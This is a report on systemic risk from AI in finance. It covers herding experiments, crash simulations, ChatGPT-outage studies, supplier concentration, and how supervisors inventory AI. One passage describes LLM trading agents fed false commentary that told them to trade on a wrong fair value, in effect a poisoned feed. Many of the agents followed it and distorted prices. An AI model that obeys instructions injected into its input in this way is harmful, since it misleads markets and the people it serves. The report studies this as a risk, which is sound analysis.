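Outside the middle range, both kinds of investor chose correctly. Within it, the Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The thirty copies of R1 split, so sharing a model did not make them act alike, at least where the problem had no single right answer. Some reasoned that the others would stay because that was best for everyone, while others assumed that half would leave, or guarded against the worst case. Tiny numerical differences between the calls were enough to make identical copies reason differently.

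When Anand and colleagues added the risk of default, the fund paid either its full return or nothing, with the same average as before. The language models calculated the average and didn't change their behaviour, but the Q-learning agents withdrew at almost every value of θ, including values at which staying was clearly better. An agent that stayed and got nothing lowered its estimate of the value of staying, withdrew the next time and so rarely discovered its mistake. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. All thirty agents learned separately, but they used the same method and had much the same experience, so they made the same mistake without sharing a supplier, like the twenty lenders with in-house models.

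### When every agent reads the same news

Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* looked at what happens when the information itself is shared.

The researchers first gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained and measured how closely the remainders moved together. Across the 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more closely correlated when the models were more capable. Capability and a shared developer together accounted for roughly half of the variation between pairs, but a shared developer made no significant difference on its own. Averaging over any number of such models would leave a variance of at least 0.010, about half of a single model's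 0.021. The variance formula gives the same kind of floor for shared failures.

The 21 pairs are not independent because they come from only seven models, so the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. The remainder also includes more than error, since two competent models that both take analysts' opinions into account will look correlated on this measure. The researchers accept that some of this behaviour may be well reasoned.

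They then built a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each run mixed copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) with traders who bought and sold at random. The more language-model traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With no random traders, the average gap between the two was between 1.3 and 2.1. Trading alike made the market work better because the models all bought when the asset was cheap.

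In another set of runs, every trader received eight comments in every round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. This time the average gap grew with the share of language-model traders, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was false.

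The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were following an instruction as well as believing a rumour. This makes the test more like a poisoned data feed than ordinary bad news. The evidence for the claim in the title is also limited. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, most often traded in the wrong direction, which fits the claim, but three models is a very small sample. The market runs also did not vary how alike the agents were while holding everything else fixed. The researchers showed that stronger models behave more alike and, separately, that agents misled together can do great damage. The idea that stronger models make a market riskier on balance is an inference from those two results.

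### When risk limits do the selling

None of these experiments included the automatic risk limits that keep a spiral going. Kohli's simulation includes them, although its agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models. The agents invest for clients in twenty large US companies, with share returns from 1990 to 2022 as the background. Each agent's opinions are partly common to all models, partly specific to its provider and partly personal to the client. Kohli took the common part from the correlations in the study of language-model traders. Half of the agents use a volatility target and 30% use a drawdown control, and the agents' orders move prices.

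Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The effect is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when the agents hold 1% of the market, 141 when they hold 5%, and 216 when they hold 15%. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once did about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as traditional automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

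In the simulation, going from fully independent opinions to a single model provider did not increase market-wide selling and may have reduced it slightly. An agent that rates one company highly usually sells shares in another to buy it, so shared opinions crowd investors into the same few shares without bringing down the whole market. The risk limits make everyone sell everything at once, so the remedies that worked act on trading rules rather than on the choice of model.

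This result depends on how Kohli built the agents, since their opinions are mostly about which shares are better than others. A shared model could also lower its users' opinion of shares in general, which Kohli tested with a five-day burst of false pessimism. When the burst reached every provider's users, the market fell by about 122 to 128 basis points, however many providers there were. Concentration mattered a good deal when the burst reached only one provider's users. The market then fell by 105 basis points if that provider served 80% of the agents, 67 if it served 40% and 19 if it served 10%.

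Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents holding 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had started buying back before the market reached the bottom. In this simulation, the agents were more dangerous in fast crashes than in long declines.

From the simulation Kohli derives a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's account:

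index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

σ (sigma) is the market's daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily net orders, as a share of trading volume. Y is a constant for how strongly orders move prices, and κ is the feedback described earlier. With Y at 1, volatility at 1%, s at 4% and no feedback (κ = 0), the index is 20. If κ is 0.2 instead, the index is 25.

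Kohli simulated 240 economies with random settings, calculated the index in the first half of each and used it to forecast the worst selling in the second half. In the 80 economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, the similarity of their opinions 12% and the concentration of providers none. Leaving κ out made no difference. The forecasts were off by an average of 39 basis points, compared with a typical value of 87.

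If this result held in real markets, a supervisor worried about market-wide selling would learn more from daily totals of automated orders than from a list of which firms use which model. But the index uses a formula taken from the price rule of the simulator that produced the test data, so the test favored it over the other measures. Kohli says the conversion into basis points will need recalculating once real data on automated orders exist.

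### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Agents | Information | Automatic risk limits | Did they act together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Four language models | A separate hint for each agent | No | No copying, until told when it paid |
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning agents | The same for all | No | Yes |
| Anand and colleagues | Copies of one language model | The same for all | No | Not when the best choice depended on the others |
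| *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* | Copies of one language model in each market | The same commentary for all | No | Yes, for good or ill |
| Kohli | Rule-based agents | Partly shared | Yes | Yes, with any number of providers |

The finding that language models herd less than people is compatible with the finding that they share a component that does not diversify away. Suppose two traders always follow their own hints, as the models nearly always did in the slow-price version. If the hints are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the traders take the same side 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If both traders receive the same hint, they take the same side every time. Hansen and Lee would score the traders as equally independent-minded in both cases, because neither copies the other. They say they did not set out to study the effect of many firms using one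 model.

Shared information was not enough to align the copies of R1, though, because each copy's best choice depended on what the others would do, and their identical instructions did not settle that. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy a slightly different private signal about the economy, all thirty settled on the same kind of rule, to withdraw if the signal was below a certain level. With θ at 0.55, sixteen then withdrew and fourteen stayed. They now reasoned alike and split only because their signals differed. Across the experiments, a shared model seems to align trades most when firms feed it the same data and the data point to one answer. Two firms that run the same model on different data may trade less alike than two that run rival models on the same news feed.

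The effect of similarity also depends on which trades the agents can make. In the single-asset market, agents who shared an opinion could act on it only by buying or selling that asset. Kohli's agents could switch between companies, so their similar trades largely cancelled out across the index. None of the experiments included investors who had borrowed heavily and had to sell to repay their lenders. Such forced sales would probably make a spiral worse.

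### Evidence from real markets

Evidence that AI makes real markets move together is hard to get, and the FSB had found little of it by October 2025. Investors who use AI differ from those who don't in many other ways, so researchers have studied ChatGPT outages, which take the tool away from everybody at once for reasons that should have nothing to do with the stock market.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. It fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage and companies owned largely by institutions that trade often. The short-run effect of trades on prices also fell, as did the variance of returns. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes share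 prices more informative in the long run. Their results show that investors were using ChatGPT in ways that moved the market, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether those investors were trading alike.

Since the FSB's judgement, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) has compared trading in 2,340 US stocks during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the five previous trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6% during outages. Stocks also moved together less, with one common factor explaining 11.4% of price movements across the market, down from 17.0% at normal times. The volatility that stocks shared with the whole market fell by 27.5%, more than twice the drop in company-specific volatility.

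This is the most direct field evidence that a widely used model makes investors act alike, and it is consistent with the FSB's concern. But the evidence is stronger for prices than for orders. If ChatGPT pushed retail investors onto the same side of the market, the imbalance between their buying and selling should have shrunk during outages, but He found no significant change in its size. The imbalance did vary more from one interval to the next, which is indirect evidence at best.

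Cheng and colleagues and He both found that trades moved prices less and that volatility fell while ChatGPT was down, but they also disagree about why. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to informed traders leaving the market, while He attributes it to an overreacting crowd losing its common source. The main evidence for He's explanation is that, when ChatGPT was working, heavy retail selling came before further price falls over the next few minutes and a recovery over the following days, which would be expected if investors had oversold. However, the difference between outages and normal times is mostly significant only at the 10% level, and buying showed no clear pattern of this kind.

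The evidence on the cost of trading is mixed too. He found that the effective spread, roughly the gap between what buyers pay and sellers receive, was 4.4% narrower during outages, so trading was slightly cheaper without ChatGPT. But spreads widened when Italy banned ChatGPT, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). The ban lasted weeks rather than hours and also made analysts' forecasts less accurate, so it may have removed useful information that a short outage does not.

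He had no records of what investors asked ChatGPT or of individual accounts, so he could not link anyone's use of it to their trades. Most of these investors would also be missing from a sector-wide inventory, because they are private individuals who consult a chatbot on their own, and the firms that carry out their orders may not know it.

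## How concentrated are the suppliers behind financial AI?

Financial firms often use the same AI model because only a few companies make good ones. Few companies make the chips or run the data centres that these models need, so two firms with different models may still depend on the same chip maker or data centre operator. Supervisors and researchers have begun to measure this dependence, mostly by asking firms to name their suppliers.

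### From chips to applications

The FSB divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers, using a scheme from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks:

- Specialised computer chips do the calculations. This is the most concentrated layer, and its main companies include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and TSMC.
- Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Alibaba rent out computing power. A rival would have to invest enormous sums, and customers who want to leave face high switching costs.
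- Training data is partly public, but much of it belongs to companies that collect it from their own users. A service with more users gathers more data, which improves the service and attracts more users.
- Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek use the data to train foundation models. The high cost of training keeps most newcomers out.
- Software companies build the applications that a bank's staff or customers actually use. Some kinds of application have many suppliers and others only a few.

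A firm buying AI mostly sees the choice in the last layer of the supply chain, the finished tools. An insurer might compare ten claims-handling tools, eight of which run on models from three developers. If those developers all rent computing power from the same two cloud companies, and both companies fill their data centres with Nvidia's chips, the insurer has much less choice than it seems.

The layers also differ in how quickly a problem would cause harm. When a cloud service stops, the applications on it can stop within minutes. If a chip maker stopped deliveries, existing data centres would keep running, and customers would notice the shortage over months. A gap in the training data may cause no trouble until an unusual kind of borrower applies for a loan. High concentration in chips is therefore a less immediate threat to a bank's daily operations than the same concentration in cloud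 services.

### Dependence without a contract

Vertical integration means that one company works in several layers. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and develops its own models. Three BIS economists, in a contribution to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), note that some companies are active in all five layers. They also find that the seven largest AI companies, all American, have a combined market value more than twice that of the next thirteen.

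This can benefit customers, because a model that a cloud company has tuned for its own data centres can be fast, cheap and easy to set up. But the FSB warns that providers may bundle their services, or set prices and conditions that discourage customers from using a rival's technology. A bank that rents storage, a language model and a document-search tool under three contracts may have only one supplier, and a dispute with that supplier or a failure there could cut off all three services.

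Many banks depend on chip makers indirectly, through the cloud companies they rent from, which makes the chip makers nth-party providers. A bank can also download a published foundation model and run it without dealing with the developer. Firms can use the free software libraries that AI systems rely on in the same way, and the FSB points out that a firm has little recourse if a library contains a serious bug.

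In the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Vice-President Boris Vujčić lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the things that amplify operational risk. A special feature in the same issue, Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, covers the concentration of model and cloud suppliers. According to EconoTimes, it adds that financial institutions are also exposed through companies whose businesses AI is changing. A bank that used no AI could still lose money if it had lent to a call-centre operator that could not work without one developer's model. The feature draws largely on existing surveys and cautions that they differ in their definitions, questions and populations, so its findings on shared suppliers are not a new count.

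### What British firms report

The most detailed public figures come from Britain. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. It covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Third parties had implemented 33% of the use cases, up from 17% in 2022. Their share was about 65% in human resources and in risk and compliance.

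Firms rated 16% of the third-party use cases as highly material, a judgement that could take into account the number of customers affected, the importance to business decisions and the possible effect on solvency. So only about one use case in twenty was both highly material and from an outside supplier. Foundation models accounted for 17% of all use cases, and firms rated 12% of those use cases as highly material. These self-assessments don't measure how easily a firm could replace the supplier.

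The Bank and the FCA also asked each firm to list its top three outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most common providers made up 73% of all those listed for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. In 2022 the shares were somewhat above 73% for cloud, 18% for models and 25% for data. The increase for models is probably due largely to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the 2022 results came out.

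The cloud figure is a share of the names on the firms' lists, regardless of how much each firm uses the provider, although the FSB describes it as a share of "cloud usage".

The figure for models also doesn't show how many firms depend on the top three providers. Suppose that 100 firms each list three model providers, and that the top three receive 132 of the 300 entries, or 44%. Those 132 entries could come from 44 firms that listed all three, while the other 56 listed none. They could also come from 68 firms that listed one and 32 that listed two, in which case every firm depends on at least one of the three. A supervisor would have different concerns in each case, and would need the firms' individual lists to tell which one applied.

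The figures for use cases also mostly reflect big banks. The median firm had nine use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. Small firms could therefore be far more dependent on outside suppliers without changing the overall percentage much.

The Bank of England published the fourth survey in the series, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The table compares the 2024 results with those of the 2026 survey, which are taken from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

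| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of AI systems or use cases | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the highly material ones | 35% | 53% |
| Top three providers' share of cloud relationships | 73% | 79% |

The fourth row seems the most important. In 2024, a use case from an outside supplier was about as likely to be highly material as one a firm had built itself. The 2026 figures imply that it was about 1.8 times as likely. If that is right, outside suppliers have moved from peripheral parts of firms' business towards more central ones, which matters more than the modest rise in their overall share.

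The rise from 35% to 53% may not be entirely real. The regulators warned against direct comparison because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed, and the cloud figure for 2026 includes other computing services. The survey was also voluntary, according to Whittaker (2026), of the law firm Burges Salmon, so firms keen on AI may have been more willing to fill it in. A few large banks joining or leaving could shift the fourth row by several points. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but measuring how much of it is real would require following the same firms from one survey to the next.

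Firms often know little about the AI systems they buy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, reports that only 24% of firms said they deeply understood their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that the systems were safe. A supervisor who asks these firms about the training data or the underlying model may learn only what the suppliers have told them.

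People still make most of the sensitive decisions. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Losing a supplier would therefore more often leave staff without AI help than stop a transaction.

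### Which developers firms use

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked firms around the world which developers' AI models they used. Of the 342 financial firms that answered, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's, 20% Meta's and 15% DeepSeek's. Only 5% used no foundation model. More fintechs (young technology-based financial firms) used OpenAI's models than traditional institutions did, at 85% compared with 64%.

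Counting entries, as in the British survey, gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 64% of the total for the ten companies in the published chart. This is well above the British figure of 44%, but that figure is older, and 198 of the 342 firms were fintechs. The BIS economists put the top five's share of the models that respondents used at over 80%. In the chart, the share for financial firms is slightly lower, at about 79%.

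For cloud services, 46% of the firms used AWS, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google. The Cambridge researchers stress that such figures are shares of respondents, not of the market. They also expect the ranking of developers to have changed since they collected the answers.

Surveys elsewhere measure adoption more than concentration. The FSB reports that in 2024 over 90% of the AI users in a survey by FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, used chatbots from AI companies, and that many smaller Swiss institutions relied entirely on outside providers for AI. In August 2026, the Bank of Japan found that over 90% of the country's financial institutions used generative AI, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026). Neither result establishes how concentrated the suppliers are, because 90% adoption is possible with one dominant developer or with ten of equal size.

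### Two ways to lose a supplier

On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world for much of the day. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in the United States had trouble reaching their accounts. The fault was in the cloud layer and did not involve AI models, but an AI tool that depended on the affected services would have stopped too.

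The British regulators had asked firms a year earlier to name their main cloud providers, so they had at least a partial list of AWS's customers among the 118 respondents. But a provider's name isn't enough to predict which firms an outage will affect, because it doesn't show which data centres a firm relies on, or whether a firm that rents from Microsoft also buys software from a company that rents from AWS.

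The second loss had a legal cause. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Renting from a second cloud company would not have helped a firm, because the models were unavailable from all of them. Firms still running one of Anthropic's older models did not need to replace it.

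To find out which firms were exposed, a supervisor would have needed to know which version of the model each firm used and for what. Surveys could not have shown this. The Cambridge figure of 35% covers all of Anthropic's models, so it is at most a rough upper limit on the share of firms in that sample that used this one. Britain's 2026 survey did not open until July, so the latest survey when the order took effect was from 2024. The Cambridge researchers found that only a fraction of regulators collected data on the firms they supervise and those firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

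Nineteen days would do the most harm where the task was critical and the model hard to replace. A bank that had built a fraud-screening system around one of the models would have had to either switch the system off or run it on a replacement it had not fully tested. Hundreds of firms could face that choice at the same time, which would make it a problem for supervisors as well as for the firms.

### Can open models and second suppliers help?

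The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, so anyone can download and run it. A firm that keeps a copy on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises prices or withdraws later versions. The FSB suggests these models could lower barriers to entry and reduce dependence on particular providers. Small language models also help, because they need much less computing power to run.

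Some firms already have the equipment to run open models themselves. In the Cambridge survey, more than a third of traditional institutions ran AI on their own premises or in a local cloud. But in mid-2025 the FSB found that closed models were still more capable overall and more widely used, and only six of the 25 top-ranked language models on one popular leaderboard had open licences. A firm that runs an open model on a rented cloud server also depends on the cloud provider instead of the model's developer.

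Open models protect a firm against losing its supplier, but they do little to prevent correlated failure. Banks that download the same model share its weaknesses, and no developer can correct all the copies with a single update. Supervisors may also find it harder to notice that many banks depend on the same model, because a free download may leave no contract to record in a supplier register.

The other obvious remedy is to have more than one supplier. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that the trade association techUK published a paper in November 2026 on how more competition and supplier choice in AI and cloud services could help British finance grow. But firms can create only so much choice by shopping around. The business publication Raconteur quotes minutes of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, in which financial leaders concluded that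 concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", especially in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce.

Many firms already use several developers, and answers to the Cambridge survey imply an average of about 2.6 per firm. But two suppliers protect a firm only if each can take over the other's work. Suppose two models are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of each other. A bank that uses one for fraud checks and the other for customer service will have at least one of those services down about 2% of the time, twice as often as if it used a single model for both. If either model can do both jobs, the bank loses service only when both models are down, which is 0.01% of the time.

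That last figure assumes that the two models fail independently. If half of each model's downtime comes from a cloud company that hosts both, the bank will have neither model about 0.5% of the time, so the backup halves the downtime instead of cutting it by a factor of a hundred. The FSB adds that using too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage, and a bank has to keep testing the backup as both models change.

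A backup plan that works for one bank may fail when every bank uses it at once. If a developer that handles 40% of a sector's AI work goes offline, the other developers must take on two-thirds more work than usual to cover for it. They may not have the capacity, particularly if most of the affected firms have chosen the same second supplier. Each bank can test its own switch when demand is normal and find that it works, but someone has to compare the banks' plans to discover that thirty of them would switch to the same supplier.

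## What do supervisors collect from firms today?

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members what they collected from firms about AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on how widely firms use AI, but little of that data would show which firms depend on the same model.

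### What the authorities reported

Most authorities rely on questionnaires. Research using public data is the second most common method, and over a third of the authorities with supervisory powers have some form of supervisory reporting on AI, in which firms send information directly to their supervisor. Some authorities also analyse job advertisements or hold workshops with firms. Others track inventories of AI use cases in the financial sector, the closest any authority comes to a sector-wide inventory. The FSB mentions these inventories only in passing, and a list of use cases may not show which ones share a model.

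Fewer than half of the authorities collect their data every year, and none collects it more often. An annual survey could easily miss an episode like the nineteen-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models. If firms answered during such an episode, the survey could record their temporary replacements as their usual models.

One faster source is the survey of businesses that the US Census Bureau publishes every two weeks. Its two questions about AI are whether the firm uses it to produce goods or services and whether it plans to within six months. The answers showed that lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025, but not whose models they were using. The survey also covers the largest financial institutions unevenly.

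Participation in surveys is mostly voluntary, which can distort the results. Suppose 120 of the 200 firms in a sector use AI. If 80% of those firms answer a survey but only 40% of the others do, the supervisor will receive answers from 96 users and 32 non-users. The survey will then show that 75% of firms use AI, when the true figure is 60%. It could overstate a developer's importance in the same way if that developer's customers were more likely to answer than other firms.

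Authorities know most about what a single firm can report about itself. Many ask how firms govern their AI and whether they use applications from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how critical those applications are. To assess market correlations, a few ask firms to rank herding and the use of common models against other AI risks. These rankings are opinions rather than data, and firms have little to base them on because they can't see their rivals' models.

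### Definitions, cost and criticality

The FSB sorted the authorities' difficulties into three groups, the first of which concerns definitions. Some authorities use the definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development or the one in the EU's AI Act, others have written their own, and a few have none. Firms also describe the same arrangement in different ways. A bank that buys and modifies a model may report the result as a third-party model or as one it developed internally. If ten banks modify the same developer's model and five of them report it as their own work, a count of third-party models will include only half of the banks that depend on that developer. This problem is probably worst for foundation models, because firms often adapt them.

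The second difficulty is that surveys take up time at both firms and authorities, and authorities often have to go back to firms to understand their answers. Authorities also struggle to monitor AI suppliers that fall outside financial regulation.

Some authorities suggested limiting surveys to a few high-value questions. One got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, and credited simple questions and a form that firms with little to report could finish quickly. Those firms are the most likely to ignore a long questionnaire, so a short one should also reduce the bias in the example of the 200 firms. But a short survey leaves less room for details such as a model's version, which supervisors need to find firms that could fail together.

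A better form would probably help least with the third difficulty, judging criticality. A firm can estimate what it would lose if a service stopped, but the danger to the sector also depends on how many other firms rely on the same provider, model or training data. For example, a bank might rate its document-reading tool as unimportant because an outsourcing company could take over the work. If that company uses the same model as the tool, and so do the outsourcing companies that a dozen other banks would turn to, then all thirteen banks have rated their tools too low, even though each answered honestly. The FSB concluded that surveys alone may not be enough to assess criticality.

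The authorities that the FSB interviewed preferred to keep their frameworks technology-neutral, meaning that the same rules and forms apply whatever technology a firm uses. They planned to write AI-specific frameworks only if they had to. Technology-neutral rules go out of date more slowly, and firms don't have to fill in a new form for each new technology. The drawback is that AI can be hard to identify within broader categories. Many authorities already collect reports on cyber incidents and outside suppliers, for instance, but they find it hard to pick out the parts that involve AI.

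Most respondents planned to collect more information. Some were considering standardised reporting requirements, and the FSB noted that adding questions to an existing return may be more efficient than running another survey.

### The lists that firms keep for themselves

Firms hold much of the detail that these surveys lack. Regulators in several countries expect each firm to keep an inventory of its models or AI use cases, mainly so that the firm's own managers can control them. The rules differ in what a firm must list, and those differences determine whether a supervisor could later combine the lists.

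The newest rules are guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that sections 3 and 4 apply from October 2027 and that firms have until October 2028 to meet sections 5 and 6. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agentic AI.

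MAS's November 2025 draft gives the clearest picture of the inventory MAS had in mind. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, a firm would list its AI "use cases, systems or models" with their key attributes and review the list regularly to cover newer kinds of AI. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026) says these attributes include purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies and life-cycle stage. The list would also include third-party AI, according to the consultancy Waystone (2026).

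The "or" in the first of those descriptions could make the lists hard to combine. A bank that runs one language model for five tasks could record five use cases or one model, and either would seem to satisfy the draft.

Firms would also rate each use of AI. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, another law firm's analysis of the draft, lists three factors in the rating: the harm that a failure would do to the firm, its customers and others; the complexity of the AI; and how far the firm relies on it without human oversight. A sector-wide view would need similar ratings, but each firm would rate its own uses without knowing what other firms depend on.

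Hogan Lovells describes the guidelines as non-binding, but thinks MAS is increasingly likely to check firms' AI governance in routine inspections and in thematic reviews, which examine one topic across several firms. MAS would then see the lists at the firms it visited. A thematic review could get closer to a sector-wide view than a routine inspection, because the same team would look at several firms' lists at about the same time.

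There was disagreement about how far down the supply chain the list should reach. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, asked MAS to concentrate on AI that firms buy directly, rather than AI inside the services their suppliers provide. There is a practical case for this, because a large bank has many suppliers, any of which might add a language model to an existing product, and the bank can't easily inspect them all. But the lists would then leave out the foundation model behind the forty lenders' scoring tools, because it is inside a supplier's service.

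The final MAS guidelines seem to take the opposite approach, at least on responsibility. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, firms are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. But a firm can be accountable for a supplier's model without knowing which model it is.

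Britain's principles on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They reach fewer firms than Singapore's guidelines but go into more detail about each model. A bank should keep an inventory that records each model's purpose, how staff actually use it, its assumptions and limits, any validation findings and who is responsible for it. The inventory should also help the bank spot dependencies among its own models. The principles cover bought-in models too. They do not single out generative or agentic AI, but their definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so a language model can qualify.

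SS1/23 covers only part of the sector. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It leaves out insurers and most small banks, and small firms may depend most heavily on outside suppliers. Supervisors can ask a bank for its inventory, but banks do not send it in regularly.

Canada's Guideline E-23 will have a wider reach. Issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, the federal supervisor, it will cover banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions from May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, with no exception for generative systems or agents. Each institution should keep a central inventory of its models, including those from vendors, but can leave out models that pose negligible risk. Like the British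 principles, the guideline concerns a firm's control of its own models, and it does not require firms to report regularly to the supervisor.

A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India made the most extensive proposal. Its 2025 report recommended that regulated firms list their AI models and use cases, the groups of people affected, dependencies, risks and complaints. Firms would update the list at least every six months and make it available for inspections and audits. The committee also proposed a sector-wide repository to track adoption, concentration and systemic weaknesses.

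None of the other schemes compared here would combine firms' lists in this way. But the committee also wanted the repository to anonymise the firms. If this hid their names from supervisors as well as the public, a supervisor could learn that thirty lenders shared a faulty model without knowing which ones to warn. The report's recommendations do not bind firms by themselves.

In the United States, banks built their model inventories around SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. A bank was expected to list models that were in use, in development or recently retired. For each, it recorded the purpose, inputs, outputs, last update, responsible staff and any underlying components, which could include other models. The list of components would in principle have included a foundation model inside a purchased tool.

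SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but examiners used it much like a checklist, and a bank with gaps in its validation records could receive a formal demand to fix them. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

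The April 2026 revision loosened the guidance on inventories. The agencies call an inventory common industry practice and state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner can still ask to see the list, but has less power to insist that it be complete.

| Rules | What the firm lists | Generative and agentic AI | Bought-in models | Who sees the list |
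|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2026 guidelines (inventory as in the 2025 draft) | AI use cases, systems or models, with data and dependencies | Yes; more guidance on agents may follow | Yes | MAS, probably on inspection |
| UK, SS1/23 | Models, with uses, limits and validation findings | Not named, but can qualify as models | Yes | PRA, on request |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | Models with more than negligible risk | Yes, within AI methods generally | Yes | Supervisor, in reviews |
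| India, 2025 committee proposals | AI models, use cases, dependencies, risks and complaints | Yes, within AI generally | As dependencies | Inspectors and auditors; a separate repository for the sector |
| US, SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | Models, with inputs, components and updates | Not considered in 2011 | Yes | Examiners |
| US, revised guidance (April 2026) | Models, as common practice | No | Yes | Examiners |

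### The American position in late 2026

Since the April revision, the guidance for American banks on managing models covers an ordinary statistical model that scores loans, but not a language model that reads the applicants' documents. The opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the 2011 approach suited predictable statistical models and fitted language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed the old framework without replacing it.

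The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even a chatbot that answers questions about branch opening hours, whereas in most discussion of AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. The change of name does little harm by itself, but it gives the authorities one more definition to reconcile when they compare data across borders.

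The framework has sixteen components, ranging from permitted uses to internal audit, and the OCC considers it more relevant to generative and agentic systems than to other models. Examiners should focus on the consequences of a failure and on how much the system can do without a person, not on how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This is a sensible way to examine one bank, but two banks could put the same model in different risk tiers, so a supervisor who compared only their highest-tier systems might not notice that they shared it.

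According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank's inventory "may" link each system's permitted uses to its owner, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and backup arrangements. Provenance, meaning where a system came from, is the item that could identify a shared foundation model. Reports to the bank's own management may include concentrations. The OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, so examiners could find that some banks keep detailed inventories and others keep none, all within the rules.

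The framework also avoids implying "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". The April guidance advises banks to assess their conventional models together as well as individually. Banks therefore have official encouragement to look for common weaknesses among their conventional models, but not among their language models, which are more likely to share a developer.

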